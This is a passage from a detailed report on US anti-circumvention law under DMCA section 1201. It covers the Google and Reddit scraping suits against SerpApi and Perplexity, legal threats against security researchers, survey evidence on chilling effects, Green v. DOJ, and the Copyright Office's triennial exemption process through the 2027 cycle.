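Google filed a narrower complaint in August, relying on its license with Reddit, agreements with two unnamed companies, and its privacy policy. On November 9 the judge found all four inadequate, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until November 30 to amend again, or the case would end permanently. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was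 lawful.

The requirement of the owner's authority is a limit, but companies may be able to meet it with better contracts. Google could ask future licensors to state that they authorize SearchGuard. The ruling on ordinary search results would be much harder to overcome, because a contract can't make facts and links copyrightable.

### Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit has had more success with a similar claim. In October 2025 it sued SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Reddit (2025) alleged that the scraping companies had taken Reddit material from almost three billion Google results pages in two weeks. To find out where Perplexity got its data, Reddit published a test post that only Google's search engine could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answers included the post's contents.

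Google and OpenAI pay to use Reddit's content, and Reddit argued that scraping removed Perplexity's reason to pay. Reddit was also concerned about privacy, because a scraper may keep copies of posts that users later delete, such as those about addiction or mental health.

Critics doubt that section 1201 is the right law for scraping disputes. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that users own the copyright in their Reddit posts, and that SerpApi scraped Google rather than Reddit. Stoltz (2026), in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, warns that such suits threaten researchers and journalists, who also need automated tools to study what people post online. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), Perplexity argued that it had only bought data, and that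 section 1201 does not create liability for someone else's circumvention.

In late July 2026, days after Google's first defeat, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let most of Reddit's claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) sets out his reasons. He thought some of the excerpts in Google's results were probably long and original enough to qualify for copyright. Reddit had also described specific terms in its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorized access, and alleged that it owned tens of thousands of posts and comments itself. Perplexity could be liable because it had allegedly run the searches itself with SerpApi's tool.

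SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard does not control access to pages that anyone can read. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing it to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house only for its residents. The comparison is imperfect, because SearchGuard admits any stranger who uses an ordinary browser, but it is consistent with the statutory definition, which doesn't require an access control to exclude everyone. By contrast, Search Engine Journal reports that in December 2025 another New York judge dismissed a section 1201 claim against OpenAI over robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away, because the publisher had not plausibly alleged that the file controls access.

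Engelmayer did dismiss Reddit's claim under subsection (b), since SearchGuard is an access control, not a copy control. He declined to decide whether section 1201 requires a link to infringement, because he thought Reddit had alleged one anyway by claiming that Perplexity was copying the posts into a database for its AI answers.

That makes the case a poor test of Chamberlain's rule. A better test would be a case against a researcher who gets past SearchGuard to count how often people mention a drug's side effects, and publishes only the totals. The researcher could argue under Chamberlain that the project has no link to infringement, but could be liable under the Ninth Circuit's reading if the pages contained copyrighted posts whose owners had authorized the lock.

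Reddit can continue its case but still has to prove its allegations. Engelmayer also dismissed its state-law claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment, because federal copyright law overrides them. This helps explain why websites rely on section 1201 against scrapers even though it fits the problem badly. The websites may have a legitimate grievance about costs, privacy or lost income, but they have few other claims that would let them recover damages.

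## Security researchers under section 1201

Security researchers want to know whether software is safe, whereas emulator developers and web scrapers usually want the material behind an access control. To examine the program in a car, an insulin pump or a voting machine, researchers often have to get past encryption or a password check. Because the program is under copyright, this may count as circumvention even if nobody infringes. Publishing the results is also risky, because an explanation of how to bypass the protection, with sample code, can look like a circumvention tool.

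Researchers have complained since 2001 that section 1201 has a chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful work for fear of legal consequences. For years their evidence was mostly individual stories, three of which come up especially often.

### The threat over music watermarks

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, challenged the public to defeat several systems for protecting digital music. Some used watermarks, which are faint signals hidden in a recording for a player to detect. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, led a team that worked out how to remove the watermarks. The team planned to present a paper about its methods at a workshop in April 2001.

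On April 9 the RIAA's Matthew Oppenheim, who was also SDMI's secretary, urged Felten to withdraw the paper. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim (2001) accepted that the team's motives appeared scientific, but warned that publication "would subject your research team to enforcement actions under the DMCA". He argued that the contest rules permitted attacks only on the sample files SDMI had supplied. One of the watermarks was already in commercial use on DVD-Audio discs, so the paper could help people attack music outside the contest.

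Oppenheim sent copies of the letter to Princeton's general counsel, the head of Felten's department, the workshop's program chair and the commanding officer of the Naval Research Laboratory, where the chair worked. According to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, the threats extended to members of the program committee and their employers. The team withdrew the paper in late April. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Felten (2001) explained that the authors had decided "not to expose ourselves, our employers, and the conference organizers to litigation".

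The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented the researchers, says in its case file *Felten v RIAA* that the team asked a federal court in June to declare that it had a right to publish. The RIAA said it had never intended to sue. The team presented the paper at another conference that August, and a judge dismissed the case in November because he saw no live dispute.

The threat delayed the paper by about four months, and nobody sued Felten over it. But no court decided whether Oppenheim was right about the law, so other researchers who received similar letters could not cite a ruling in their favor.

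### The arrest of Dmitry Sklyarov

Dmitry Sklyarov was a Russian programmer at ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that sold a program for removing the restrictions on Adobe's electronic books. Federal agents arrested him in July 2001 after he spoke about e-book security at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DoJ Press Release on Sklyarov Prosecution* (2001), he faced a single charge of trafficking in a circumvention product, and the court initially held him without bail.

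Adobe had complained to the authorities about the program but soon withdrew its complaint, and prosecutors continued without it. The program was legal in Russia, but ElcomSoft had sold copies to Americans through an American company, RegNow, according to WordDisk's *United States v. Elcom Ltd*. In August a grand jury indicted Sklyarov and ElcomSoft on five counts, including conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sklyarov & Elcomsoft Charged* (2001).

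According to a press release listed in EFF's *Intellectual Property* archive, the government agreed in December 2001 to defer Sklyarov's prosecution if he testified in the case against his employer, ElcomSoft. He had spent about three weeks in jail and five months unable to go home. A year later, a jury in San Jose acquitted ElcomSoft. The foreman told reporters that the jurors thought the program was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law. They could acquit on that basis because only a willful violation is a crime, but a company suing ElcomSoft for damages would not have had to prove willfulness.

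Sklyarov's case is weaker evidence of a threat to research than Felten's, because prosecutors charged him over a commercial product, not the talk he had already given. It still gave foreign researchers good reason to worry about traveling to the United States, since he went to jail over work that was legal where he did it.

### Sony BMG's copy protection

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs with copy-protection software called XCP. When a customer played one of these discs on a Windows computer, XCP installed a rootkit, which is software that hides files from the computer's owner. Malicious programs could also use the rootkit to hide.

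Felten and J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, knew about problems with XCP almost a month before the public did. In a request for an exemption from section 1201, quoted on Felten's blog Freedom to Tinker, they said they had delayed publication to consult their own lawyers and the university's. Halderman had particular reason to be careful because he had already been threatened with a DMCA lawsuit in October 2003, after he published research on an earlier form of CD protection (Miller 2006, *Report Details DMCA Misuses*).

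Another engineer, Mark Russinovich, revealed the rootkit on October 31, 2005, and Sony BMG recalled millions of discs. Halderman and Felten published a full analysis in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006).

Felten and Halderman wrote that their delay had left millions of people at risk for weeks longer than necessary. They were asking for an exemption, which gave them an incentive to emphasize the harm, and nobody knows how many computers an earlier warning would have protected. The security company F-Secure had also contacted Sony BMG before the news broke, so Sony BMG could have warned its customers itself. This is still the best of the three examples of harm to the public, because people could have used the withheld information to protect their computers. It is also the hardest to detect, because Sony BMG did not have to threaten the researchers to cause the delay, and the public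 learned of it only when they chose to mention it.

### Why the permanent exceptions did not reassure researchers

The permanent exceptions for encryption research and security testing both have conditions that are difficult to check in advance.

The encryption exception covers methods of scrambling information, so it might not have helped Felten's team, which was removing hidden signals. A court applying it must consider whether the researcher told the copyright owner what they found, whether they shared the results in a way meant to advance knowledge, and whether they work or study in the field or have suitable training or experience, which puts self-taught hobbyists at a disadvantage.

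The statute does not make clear whether the buyer of a router can authorize a security test without the consent of the company that wrote the router's software. A court must also consider whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer. A researcher who warns the public about a flaw could therefore weaken her defense.

Neither exception protects work that breaks another law, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The CFAA was also unclear. Neither exception lifts the ban on tools that defeat copy controls, the ban under which ElcomSoft was indicted. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who later challenged section 1201 in court, called the security testing exception "both overly narrow and vague".

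A cautious researcher can ask the manufacturer for permission, as the encryption exception requires. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues tested how well this works. Two professors and two independent researchers each wrote to companies, 75 in all, asking for permission to test one of each company's consumer products. Fifteen companies agreed, five refused and 39 never replied. The other 16 replied but never gave a decision, in some cases because the company wanted a phone call and the researchers communicated only in writing.

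Gamero-Garrido and colleagues counted 13 approvals from 33 requests by the professors, but only 2 from 20 by the independent researchers, after excluding companies that may never have received the request and those that wanted a call. Since only four people made the requests, their individual reputations may explain part of the gap. Most approvals had conditions. Four companies wanted editorial control over the published findings, which would let a manufacturer suppress the results its customers most needed.

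### How the research exemption grew

The Librarian of Congress responded to the Sony BMG affair in 2006 with a temporary exemption for testing and fixing security flaws created by the protection on CDs. An exemption in 2010 covered the protection on computer games instead. These exemptions helped researchers study known problems but did not cover searching for new ones elsewhere.

The 2015 exemption was much broader. It covered devices designed mainly for consumers, voting machines, cars and other land vehicles, and implantable medical devices that no patient was using. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, work in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm, and use what they learned primarily to improve security or safety. The Librarian of Congress delayed the exemption by a year for everything except voting machines.

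The exemption also required researchers to comply with every other applicable law. If a researcher decrypted the software in her own thermostat and, during the same test, violated the CFAA by entering the manufacturer's server, she could lose the exemption and become liable under section 1201 as well as the CFAA.

In 2018 the Librarian removed the list of eligible devices and the requirement for a controlled environment. The new rule also let researchers test computer systems they did not own, such as a building's control system, if the owner or operator agreed. The 2021 rule replaced the condition that research not violate other laws with a warning that the exemption is no defense to liability under them. The researcher with the thermostat would still be liable under the CFAA, but would no longer lose her section 1201 exemption as a result. The 2024 rule renewed the exemption.

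The exemption for security research is a substantial improvement. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars et al., 2025) describes the risks to researchers under the DMCA and similar laws as better understood than before and "in some respects considerably improved". But the exemption expires unless the Librarian of Congress renews it, and a researcher who publishes a working program to demonstrate a flaw still has to consider the ban on circumvention tools. Researchers also face legal risks beyond section 1201. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) also covers the CFAA, ordinary copyright law and contract law.

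### Threats and lawsuits

Before the 2015 exemption, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that the exemption's supporters had "put very little in the record" to show that researchers were declining to do good faith testing. There have since been three attempts to measure the problem by survey.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a U.S. government agency, convened a group of companies, researchers and civil liberties organizations. The group surveyed 414 researchers in 2016 and reported the results in NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. It recruited respondents through the press, social media and personal contacts, and acknowledged that they were probably more familiar with reporting security flaws than most researchers.

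Gamero-Garrido and colleagues emailed 1,369 people from security mailing lists and got usable answers from 110. To avoid attracting mainly people with legal grievances, they described the survey as a study of the challenges researchers face. They also placed a question about legal concerns among four others, including one about whether a project would take too long.

Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 90 researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. They announced it as a survey about threats, so it probably attracted people who had received some.

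In the 2017 survey, 22 percent of researchers had received a legal threat over their work, compared with 52 percent in the 2026 survey. The two surveys recruited people so differently that this difference does not show that threats became more common. The 2017 figure is probably closer to the truth for the field as a whole, although only 8 percent of those invited gave usable answers.

Lawsuits were much rarer. Only two of the 110 respondents in 2017 had ever been sued over their research. In 2026, 69 percent of respondents said that someone had threatened them or their employer with legal action, and 8 percent of those reported a lawsuit. Counting court cases therefore misses most of these disputes. A threatening letter costs a company very little, and Felten's experience shows that it can work without a lawsuit.

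Doe and Whittaker found that 63 percent of people who received a legal threat did not retract or change their work. Some of the others retracted or changed theirs because their employer did not want to risk a lawsuit or because they had no lawyer.

### Why abandoned work is hard to measure

In the NTIA survey, 60 percent of researchers said the possibility of a legal threat might make them hesitate to report a flaw. In the same survey, 92 percent usually reported flaws to the company or to an intermediary, and only 4 percent usually told nobody. The 60 percent figure, which people often cite as evidence of a chilling effect, does not show that those researchers gave up on reporting. The question concerned flaws that people had already found, so the survey could not count projects they never started.

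Gamero-Garrido and colleagues came closer to measuring how much research is abandoned. About half of their respondents had feared legal action, and just over half of those, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample, said the fear had made them drop or change a project. One wrote that they had "sat on a vuln for a decade", meaning they had kept quiet about a vulnerability.

But the answers were not entirely consistent. On a separate question, 38 percent agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular product, including about a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action. Some may have considered a legal problem without fearing it, or interpreted the two questions differently. Either way, the estimate depends heavily on the wording.

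The effect of legal risk on research is also hard to measure for more basic reasons. A researcher choosing between a smart lock and a smart speaker might hear that the lock's maker threatens people, so she studies the speaker and publishes a good paper. She has received no threat, faced no lawsuit and published as much as she would have otherwise, but nobody has checked the lock. Years later, she may not remember the decision. She may also have preferred the speaker because it was cheaper, in which case even she might not know how much the legal risk mattered.

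A survey of working researchers may understate the effect of legal risk because it misses people who left the field over it. It may also overstate the effect, because people who are angry about legal threats are more likely to answer. An abandoned project is not always a loss to the public, since someone else may find the same flaw, as Russinovich did with XCP.

Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, as well as eight lawyers and other professionals who help researchers. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), summarizing the results in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, report that some researchers had dropped projects or avoided whole subjects. Others had kept the flaws they found secret for fear of legal trouble, which leaves users exposed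 and makes the researcher a target for theft or bribery. Three said that strangers had offered them "life-changing money" for such flaws, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by the advocacy group disclose.io.

These interviews are good evidence that legal risk stops some valuable work. They can't show how often this happens, because Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced legal risk.

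They also help show how much of the fear comes from section 1201, which the surveys left unclear. Researchers mentioned contract law most often, because many companies' terms of service forbid independent testing. The CFAA came next, followed by the DMCA. Some said the research exemption did not fully remove their concerns. Repealing section 1201 would therefore probably help security research, but most of the legal risk that researchers now describe would remain.

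### Green v. Department of Justice

In 2016 Green and Andrew Huang, an inventor, sued the government with EFF's help, arguing that section 1201 violated the First Amendment. Green said the law had made him decline to investigate certain devices and discouraged him from telling others about flaws. He also wanted to publish a book on security research with examples of code that could get past access controls. Huang wanted to sell the NeTVCR, a device that would remove the encryption on high-definition video so people could record and edit it. One proposed use was showing a presidential debate and a commentator's live blog on the same screen.

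Green's claim against the ban on circumvention ended when the Librarian widened the research exemption in 2018, leaving his claim about his book. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., denied him a preliminary injunction in a 2022 decision, reproduced in FindLaw's *Green v. United States Department of Justice*. The government's lawyer had told the judges that the book would be legal even if a reader could piece together a circumvention tool from its code. Green therefore faced no credible threat of prosecution and lacked standing, the right to bring the claim.

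That answer is useful to authors, but it came from a government lawyer and does not bind copyright owners, who can also sue under section 1201. It also did not cover a researcher who posts the same code as a ready-to-run program, as Corley did with DeCSS.

Huang's claim failed because the court, following Corley's case, treated section 1201 as a rule about what code does and applied intermediate scrutiny. The judges compared the law to a city ordinance on billboards that advertise businesses located elsewhere. An official has to read a sign to know whether the ordinance applies, but the ordinance doesn't target any particular message. Huang's device would have let people record almost anything a modern television can display, and he offered no meaningful answer to the government's evidence that this would lead to widespread piracy.

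Green and Huang then dropped their individual claims and asked the court to strike down the bans on circumvention and access-control tools altogether. This was much harder to win, because they had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications were substantially out of proportion to its legitimate ones. In *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (August 2024), Judge Cornelia Pillard held for the D.C. Circuit that they had not identified even one unconstitutional application. Much of what section 1201 prohibits, such as breaking into a music service to listen for free, has little to do with expression. She also rejected the idea that a right to make fair use of a work includes a right of access to it. A theater critic, for example, has no constitutional right to ignore a rule against photography because he wants a picture for his review.

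Green and Huang also argued that the exemption process was a prior restraint, a system in which people need official permission before they speak. Pillard compared section 1201 to a trespassing law, which may affect a protester who wants to demonstrate on private land but applies equally to people with no message to express. She also suggested that exemptions may chill less speech than the fair use defense does, because they tell people in advance what they may do. This is a reasonable point about the exemption Green received in 2018, but it doesn't help researchers whose work falls outside an exemption, as Green's did for years before that.

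After the ruling, people can still argue that section 1201 is unconstitutional as applied to their own work, or that the Librarian granted or refused an exemption because of the content or viewpoint of someone's speech. In 2019 the trial judge had allowed the individual claims to proceed because the government had not yet shown that the law burdened Green's and Huang's speech no more than necessary. Because Green later dropped his claim against the ban on circumvention, the appeals court never decided whether the government could punish a security researcher who breaks an access control without an exemption. Pillard also expressed no opinion on Chamberlain's rule that circumvention must be linked to infringement. If a court adopted that rule, much security testing might fall outside section 1201 without an exemption or a constitutional argument.

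## Exemptions every three years

In 1998 a House committee feared that section 1201 would create a "pay-per-use society", as NTIA (2024) recalled in a letter to the Copyright Office. Congress therefore told the Librarian of Congress to review the ban on circumvention every three years and suspend it where it was blocking lawful uses. The security research exemption came out of this review process.

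### From petition to rule

The Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, runs the review. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current cycle, describes the steps:

1. Anyone may petition for a new exemption, for a wider version of an existing one, or for a renewal. Other people can then comment on the renewal petitions.
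2. The Office announces which exemptions it intends to renew and groups the remaining proposals into classes.
3. The public comments in three rounds. Supporters submit their whole case first, opponents answer, and supporters reply without adding new evidence.
4. The Office holds online hearings on points it still finds unclear, and may send participants written questions.
5. The head of the Office, called the Register of Copyrights, consults NTIA and recommends which exemptions to grant.
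6. The Librarian adopts a final rule. Its exemptions expire after three years unless the next rule renews them.

The last complete cycle ran from June 2023 to October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office received about 50 submissions on the proposed classes and held three days of hearings, according to its *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024). The Librarian almost always follows the Register's advice. Weinberg found one exception, in 2010, when the Librarian let blind readers break the digital locks on e-books to have them read aloud.

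The number of exemptions has grown as manufacturers have put software into more products:

| Year of rule | Numbered exemptions |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 2 |
| 2003 | 4 |
| 2006 | 6 |
| 2010 | 6 |
| 2012 | 5 |
| 2015 | 10 |
| 2018 | 14 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2024 | 22 |

Other counts are higher, because a single numbered exemption can cover several groups of users. Weinberg writes that the Office backed 38 exemptions for renewal in 2023, when the regulation had 21 numbered exemptions.

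### What a petitioner has to prove

Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is harming people's ability to make non-infringing uses of a particular class of works, or is likely to do so in the next three years. The Librarian also weighs whether the works are available for use, including for archives and education; how the ban affects criticism, news reporting, teaching and research; and how circumvention would affect the works' market value.

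Suppose a film professor wants to decrypt discs to show clips in class. To get an exemption, she has to identify the kind of works and the locks on them, persuade the Copyright Office that her clips are probably fair use, and show that the ban is what stops her. If she could get good enough clips by recording her screen, the Office might decide that she doesn't need one.

The Office puts the burden of proof on supporters of an exemption, though the statute barely addresses who should bear it. The Office's practical reason is that supporters know most about the harm they suffer. This makes sense for facts about a professor's course, but less sense for how a manufacturer's lock works, which the manufacturer usually knows better. NTIA doubts that the burden of producing evidence should always fall on supporters.

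The Office can investigate on its own but rarely does. In 2021 FloSports, a sports streaming company, petitioned for an exemption to record livestreamed events, then dropped out before the comment rounds. The Free Software Foundation sent a supporting comment with 230 signatures, but the Office found the proposal too unclear and recommended against it. Other people who might have benefited didn't get a proper hearing, although the Office could reasonably conclude that FloSports didn't need the exemption very much, since it had stopped arguing for it.

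### Phone unlocking

In the 2000s, American phone companies often sold phones at a discount and programmed them to work only on their own networks. Unlocking a phone means changing its software so the phone can connect to another company's network. The software is copyrighted, so unlocking could count as circumvention.

The Librarian first granted an exemption for unlocking phones in 2006. The Register had concluded that the locks served the phone companies' business interests and had nothing to do with protecting copyright. The Librarian granted another in 2010, this time for used phones.

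In October 2012 the Librarian withdrew permission to unlock newly bought phones, for two main reasons. Recent court rulings had made it less certain that customers owned the copies of the software on their phones, which weakened the argument that changing it was lawful. Customers could also buy unlocked phones or ask their phone company to unlock one. The exemption continued only for phones acquired before late January 2013, so people who bought a locked phone after that needed the phone company's permission to unlock it.

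NTIA had supported a broader exemption. More than 114,000 people signed a petition to the White House, which agreed with them in March 2013. Congress then passed the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which President Obama signed on August 1, 2014. The Act restored the 2010 exemption and let an owner ask someone else to do the unlocking. It also required the Librarian to consider covering other devices, such as tablets.

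But Congress did not make the permission permanent, so supporters had to ask for it again in the next cycle. The Librarian renewed it in 2015 and extended it to tablets and some other devices. Later rules added new phones and eventually all wireless devices.

The Office had a reasonable basis in the evidence for its 2012 decision. But supporters had to prove their case from the beginning every three years, so they could lose a permission that millions of people relied on even though nobody had shown that unlocking harmed copyright owners. Congress had to pass a law to reverse the result before the next cycle, and few groups of users can expect Congress to step in for them.

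### Permission without a tool

Because exemptions do not lift the tool ban, people who may lawfully break a lock still have no lawful supplier for the tool. This may be only an inconvenience for a security researcher who writes her own software, but it is a much bigger problem for a farmer who is allowed to bypass the lock on a tractor's software to repair it. He probably can't write a program to do that, and a company that writes one for him, or anyone who offers one free online, risks liability under the tool ban. NTIA warns that without outside help, many exemptions could become "a de facto nullity".

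Hiring a mechanic might not solve the problem, because the tool ban also covers services. In 2018 the Office recommended deleting a requirement that vehicle owners do the circumvention themselves, because there was a plausible argument that some help is not a prohibited service. In 2021 it recommended letting someone act "on behalf of" a patient who wants the data from a medical device. Both times it left open whether the helper would violate the tool ban, so a mechanic may be liable even if the farmer who hired him is not.

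NTIA has argued that a repair tool is not primarily for circumvention, because getting past the lock is only an incidental step in fixing the vehicle. This argument might succeed in a court that defines a tool's purpose broadly, but the courts in the DVD cases defined purpose by what the code did to the encryption.

The gap exists because an exemption for a teacher applies to one person for one purpose, but a decryption program works equally well for everyone who has a copy. If companies could sell such programs to teachers, pirates would soon have them too. This is a good argument against unrestricted sales of a program that decrypts films, but a much weaker one against sales of a tool that resets a tractor after a repair, which is of little use to anyone who wants to copy software. Congress also accepted some of this risk when it wrote permanent exceptions that allow people to supply tools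 for security testing and for making programs work together.

### Proposals for reform

In a 2017 policy study, the Copyright Office proposed that Congress let the Librarian authorize other people to help a user at the user's direction, as the 2014 phone unlocking law does. A hospital could then hire an outside technician with less legal risk. The Office thought the basic structure of the law was sound, and it opposed both creating a general right to distribute tools and limiting section 1201 to circumvention linked to infringement.

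The Office also wanted Congress to widen the permanent exceptions for security and encryption research, and to add new ones for uses such as assistive reading technology, unlocking and repair. Supporters of these familiar, mostly uncontroversial uses would then not have had to reapply every three years. Congress has not adopted these proposals, but the Office made renewals easier without new legislation, starting with the 2018 cycle.

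Two of NTIA's main complaints about the process are that it leaves unclear whether people can get help from others in using an exemption, and that the exemptions are often too narrow. In 2024, NTIA supported an exemption for repairing commercial and industrial equipment in general, but the Librarian granted one only for retail-level food preparation equipment, such as soft-serve ice cream machines. The owner of a broken industrial machine has much the same problem as a restaurant owner with a broken ice cream machine, but has to wait for another cycle and prove it separately.

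NTIA also complains that the Copyright Office often avoids deciding whether a barrier is an access control. Supporters of an exemption have reason to claim that it is, because they want protection from lawsuits. Opponents don't want to deny it, because that would narrow their own rights. Since nobody argues that the exemption is unnecessary, the Office may reject a proposal for lack of proof and leave users unsure whether their conduct was ever illegal. NTIA wants the Office to say so when it thinks section 1201 does not apply.

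Some of NTIA's smaller suggestions, such as plainer wording and more help for people without lawyers, would be easy to adopt. But NTIA thinks the process has "nearly reached the limits" of what the statute allows (Zambrano Ramos, 2024, *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World*). Major changes would have to come from Congress.

### Who takes part, and how often owners sue

The most detailed study of the procedure's costs is *Unbalanced Interests*, by Michael Weinberg, who runs New York University's Engelberg Center. He counted 96 participants in the 2024 cycle, of whom 78 supported exemptions and 18 opposed them. Weinberg is not neutral, since he was one of the supporters, but he published the full list of participants and how he classified them.

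The supporters included 20 individual academics, 15 nonprofit advocacy groups, nine companies, nine other individuals, eight trade associations and seven law clinics, where students and their teachers represent clients for free. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's antitrust division were also supporters. Of the 78 supporters, 62 had no direct financial interest in the outcome. Of the 18 opponents, 14 were trade associations and 16 had a financial interest.

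One of the two opponents without a financial interest was Author Services, a literary agency for L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. It objected to the exemption for repairing consumer devices, arguing in part that repairs would weaken manufacturers' control over their reputations. NTIA replied that section 1201 does not exist to protect reputations.

Weinberg estimates that participants spent thousands of hours on the 2024 cycle and wrote more than 1,000 pages. The hours are a rough estimate because clinics and advocacy groups don't strictly track their time. His best example of the burden is the exemption for using film clips in documentaries. Between 2010 and 2021, more than 70 companies, organizations and individuals filed over 1,200 pages about it, and supporters still had to petition again for 2024, when nobody objected.

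To compare this burden with the law's benefits, Weinberg looked for lawsuits that used the ban on circumvention and found 34. In one passage he gives 2018 as the start of the period, but his list of cases covers October 2021 to October 2024, when a single rule was in force. A few of the suits fall outside those dates, including one that began in 2013.

Weinberg considers 12 of the 34 suits close to the law's original purpose. Eight concerned unlicensed use of expensive engineering software, and four concerned photographs. One passage attributes six of the eight software suits to Dassault Systèmes, a maker of design software, but the list shows five, along with two by Cadence and one by Ansys. The photography suits made weak claims of circumvention. In two of them, the supposed access control was a website feature that disabled right-click copying.

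Of the other 22 suits, six involved video games, including Nintendo's case against the company behind Yuzu, and one involved unauthorized television broadcasts. The remaining 15 included ones about rival bakery websites, counterfeit networking equipment and an inheritance dispute.

All 12 central cases also included claims for ordinary copyright infringement. Two ended in the plaintiff's favor, eight settled confidentially and two were still open when Weinberg finished the study. In the cases with a public result, no plaintiff won on circumvention but lost on infringement. This suggests the ban on circumvention added little, although the extra claim may have led to larger settlements.

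The small number of lawsuits is weaker evidence that the ban is useless. A law that deters people may produce few lawsuits, and Weinberg did not count threatening letters. He also left out claims based only on the tool ban, which is probably more valuable to copyright owners because it stops commercial products before they reach the public. Since the period he studied, Google and Reddit have relied on section 1201 against scrapers in disputes where an ordinary infringement claim would have been difficult. His evidence therefore supports changing the rules for users much more than it supports repealing the whole section.

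Weinberg would prefer to abolish the ban on circumvention or limit it to cases involving infringement. If Congress keeps the present system, he suggests paying for public-interest representation or letting the Office renew unopposed exemptions without waiting for a petition. He calculates that the second change would have cut the number of participants in 2024 from 96 to 63.

### The case for the system

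The exemption process tells people in advance what they may do, an advantage Judge Pillard mentioned in Green's case. Under a general fair use exception, a cautious university might tell a teacher not to take the risk. The process also lets copyright owners challenge the evidence, and lets the Librarian permit short clips without allowing people to copy whole films.

Renewal is now much easier than it was during the fight over phone unlocking. A petitioner fills in a form, explains the continuing need in a paragraph or two, and swears that nothing important has changed. An opponent must show with new evidence, rather than speculation, that the earlier record is no longer reliable, for example because the law or the market has changed.

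The Office requires little from petitioners seeking renewal. In 2023 it noted that petitioners had been saying since 2018 that a Professor Buster was still working on her series of e-books, and it suggested that they provide a little more detail next time. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026), Weinberg describes his petition to renew the exemption for using other companies' materials in 3D printers. He filed it in August 2026, nobody opposed it, and by the end of October the Office had announced that it intended to recommend renewal.

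NTIA calls streamlined renewal a continued success, and the process has removed a lot of pointless work. But it might not have saved the phone-unlocking exemption in 2012, since opponents may still cite changes such as new court rulings and a growing supply of unlocked phones. Renewal also depends on somebody remembering to file. In 2024 an exemption that let people with physical disabilities use alternative controllers for video games lapsed because nobody asked to renew it. Weinberg's proposal for automatic renewal would prevent such lapses with very little burden on copyright owners, who could still object.

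### Medical devices and the 2027 cycle

The current cycle will produce a new rule in October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office received 43 renewal petitions and announced on October 28, 2026, that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices.

The medical exemption lets hospitals and independent technicians bypass the locks on software in machines such as MRI scanners. The Librarian first granted it in 2021, and two industry groups sued to overturn it. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that courts can review these exemptions under the ordinary law on federal agency rules, which gave both supporters and opponents of an exemption a way to challenge the Librarian's decision.

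The industry groups then lost on the merits. On September 1, 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that using the copyrighted programs and data to repair medical devices is fair use, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*.

Eight weeks later, the Office declined to put the exemption through streamlined renewal. Gayed (2026) describes the dispute in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investor newsletter. The medical device trade association AdvaMed, the manufacturer Philips and a group of entertainment trade associations opposed renewal. AdvaMed submitted sworn statements that the software for servicing a machine is a separate work from the software for treating patients, and that manufacturers lock and license it separately. The Office thought these statements might make the earlier record unreliable.

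The Office's decision does not necessarily conflict with the court's. The judges were reviewing a decision the Librarian had already made, while the Office had to consider whether new evidence justified reconsidering it. If manufacturers sell access to a separate servicing program, breaking its lock could cost them license fees, and lost sales count against fair use. But a manufacturer could also use such licenses to make hospitals pay for its technicians. Trimedx, an independent repair company, told the Office that locks had forced it to choose between paying the manufacturer's inflated prices and leaving a device out of service.

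Supporters must now make their full case again, as they would for a new exemption, while the existing one stays in force until October 2027. Streamlined renewal depends heavily on the absence of a determined opponent. A device maker can afford to produce new evidence every three years, but a small repair company may struggle to answer it. One of the eight petitions to renew the exemption was two sentences long, and the Office set it aside.

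Ten classes are now open for comment, and one of them includes medical repair. Together they cover the 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Hearings will follow in the spring.

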